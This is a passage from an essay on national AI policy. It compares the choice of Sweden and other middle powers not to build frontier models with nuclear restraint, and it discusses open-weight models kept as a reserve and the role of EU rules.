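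Woodward and Rogoyski still think most countries cannot afford to train models at the leaders' pace, because the cost grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers and keeping open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a reserve. *Sovereign AI* (2025) similarly advises India to build models for particular public needs instead of competing to build the most advanced ones.

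The reserve would give a country something like nuclear latency, since the reserve could keep working if a supplier cut the country off. But it could conflict with restraint elsewhere. Barnett thinks an open model that proved catastrophically dangerous would be almost impossible to recall, and countries that relied on open models would have a reason to oppose limits on their release.

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia have taken different approaches to national AI. AI Sweden, the Swedish national AI centre, trained a family of Nordic-language models called GPT-SW3, the largest of which has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters. China's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many as the largest version of Apertus. Australia's national AI plan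 of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and announced a safety institute.

These policies are not restraint in the way that giving up the bomb was, because the countries probably could not build a leading model soon at a price they would accept, and they have made no promise like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even if they made one, it would have little effect on the most advanced AI. A Swedish bomb might have encouraged other countries to build their own, so Sweden's refusal helped to limit the number of nuclear powers. But the main danger from advanced AI may come from a few companies abroad, and a country that buys their services helps to pay for their next models.

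Middle powers might achieve more by setting conditions for the models they buy. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument they discuss, thinks such countries cannot control American developers and should focus on how people use AI.

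European rules may still have some influence abroad, because changing a model's safety features for each market is expensive. Sweden helps make those rules as an EU member. Its government could support stricter terms for advanced AI without building a leading model, much as Östen Undén and Alva Myrdal worked for nuclear disarmament. But Myrdal could point to Sweden's ability to build a bomb, while a Swedish negotiator on AI would have to rely mainly on access to the European market for leverage.
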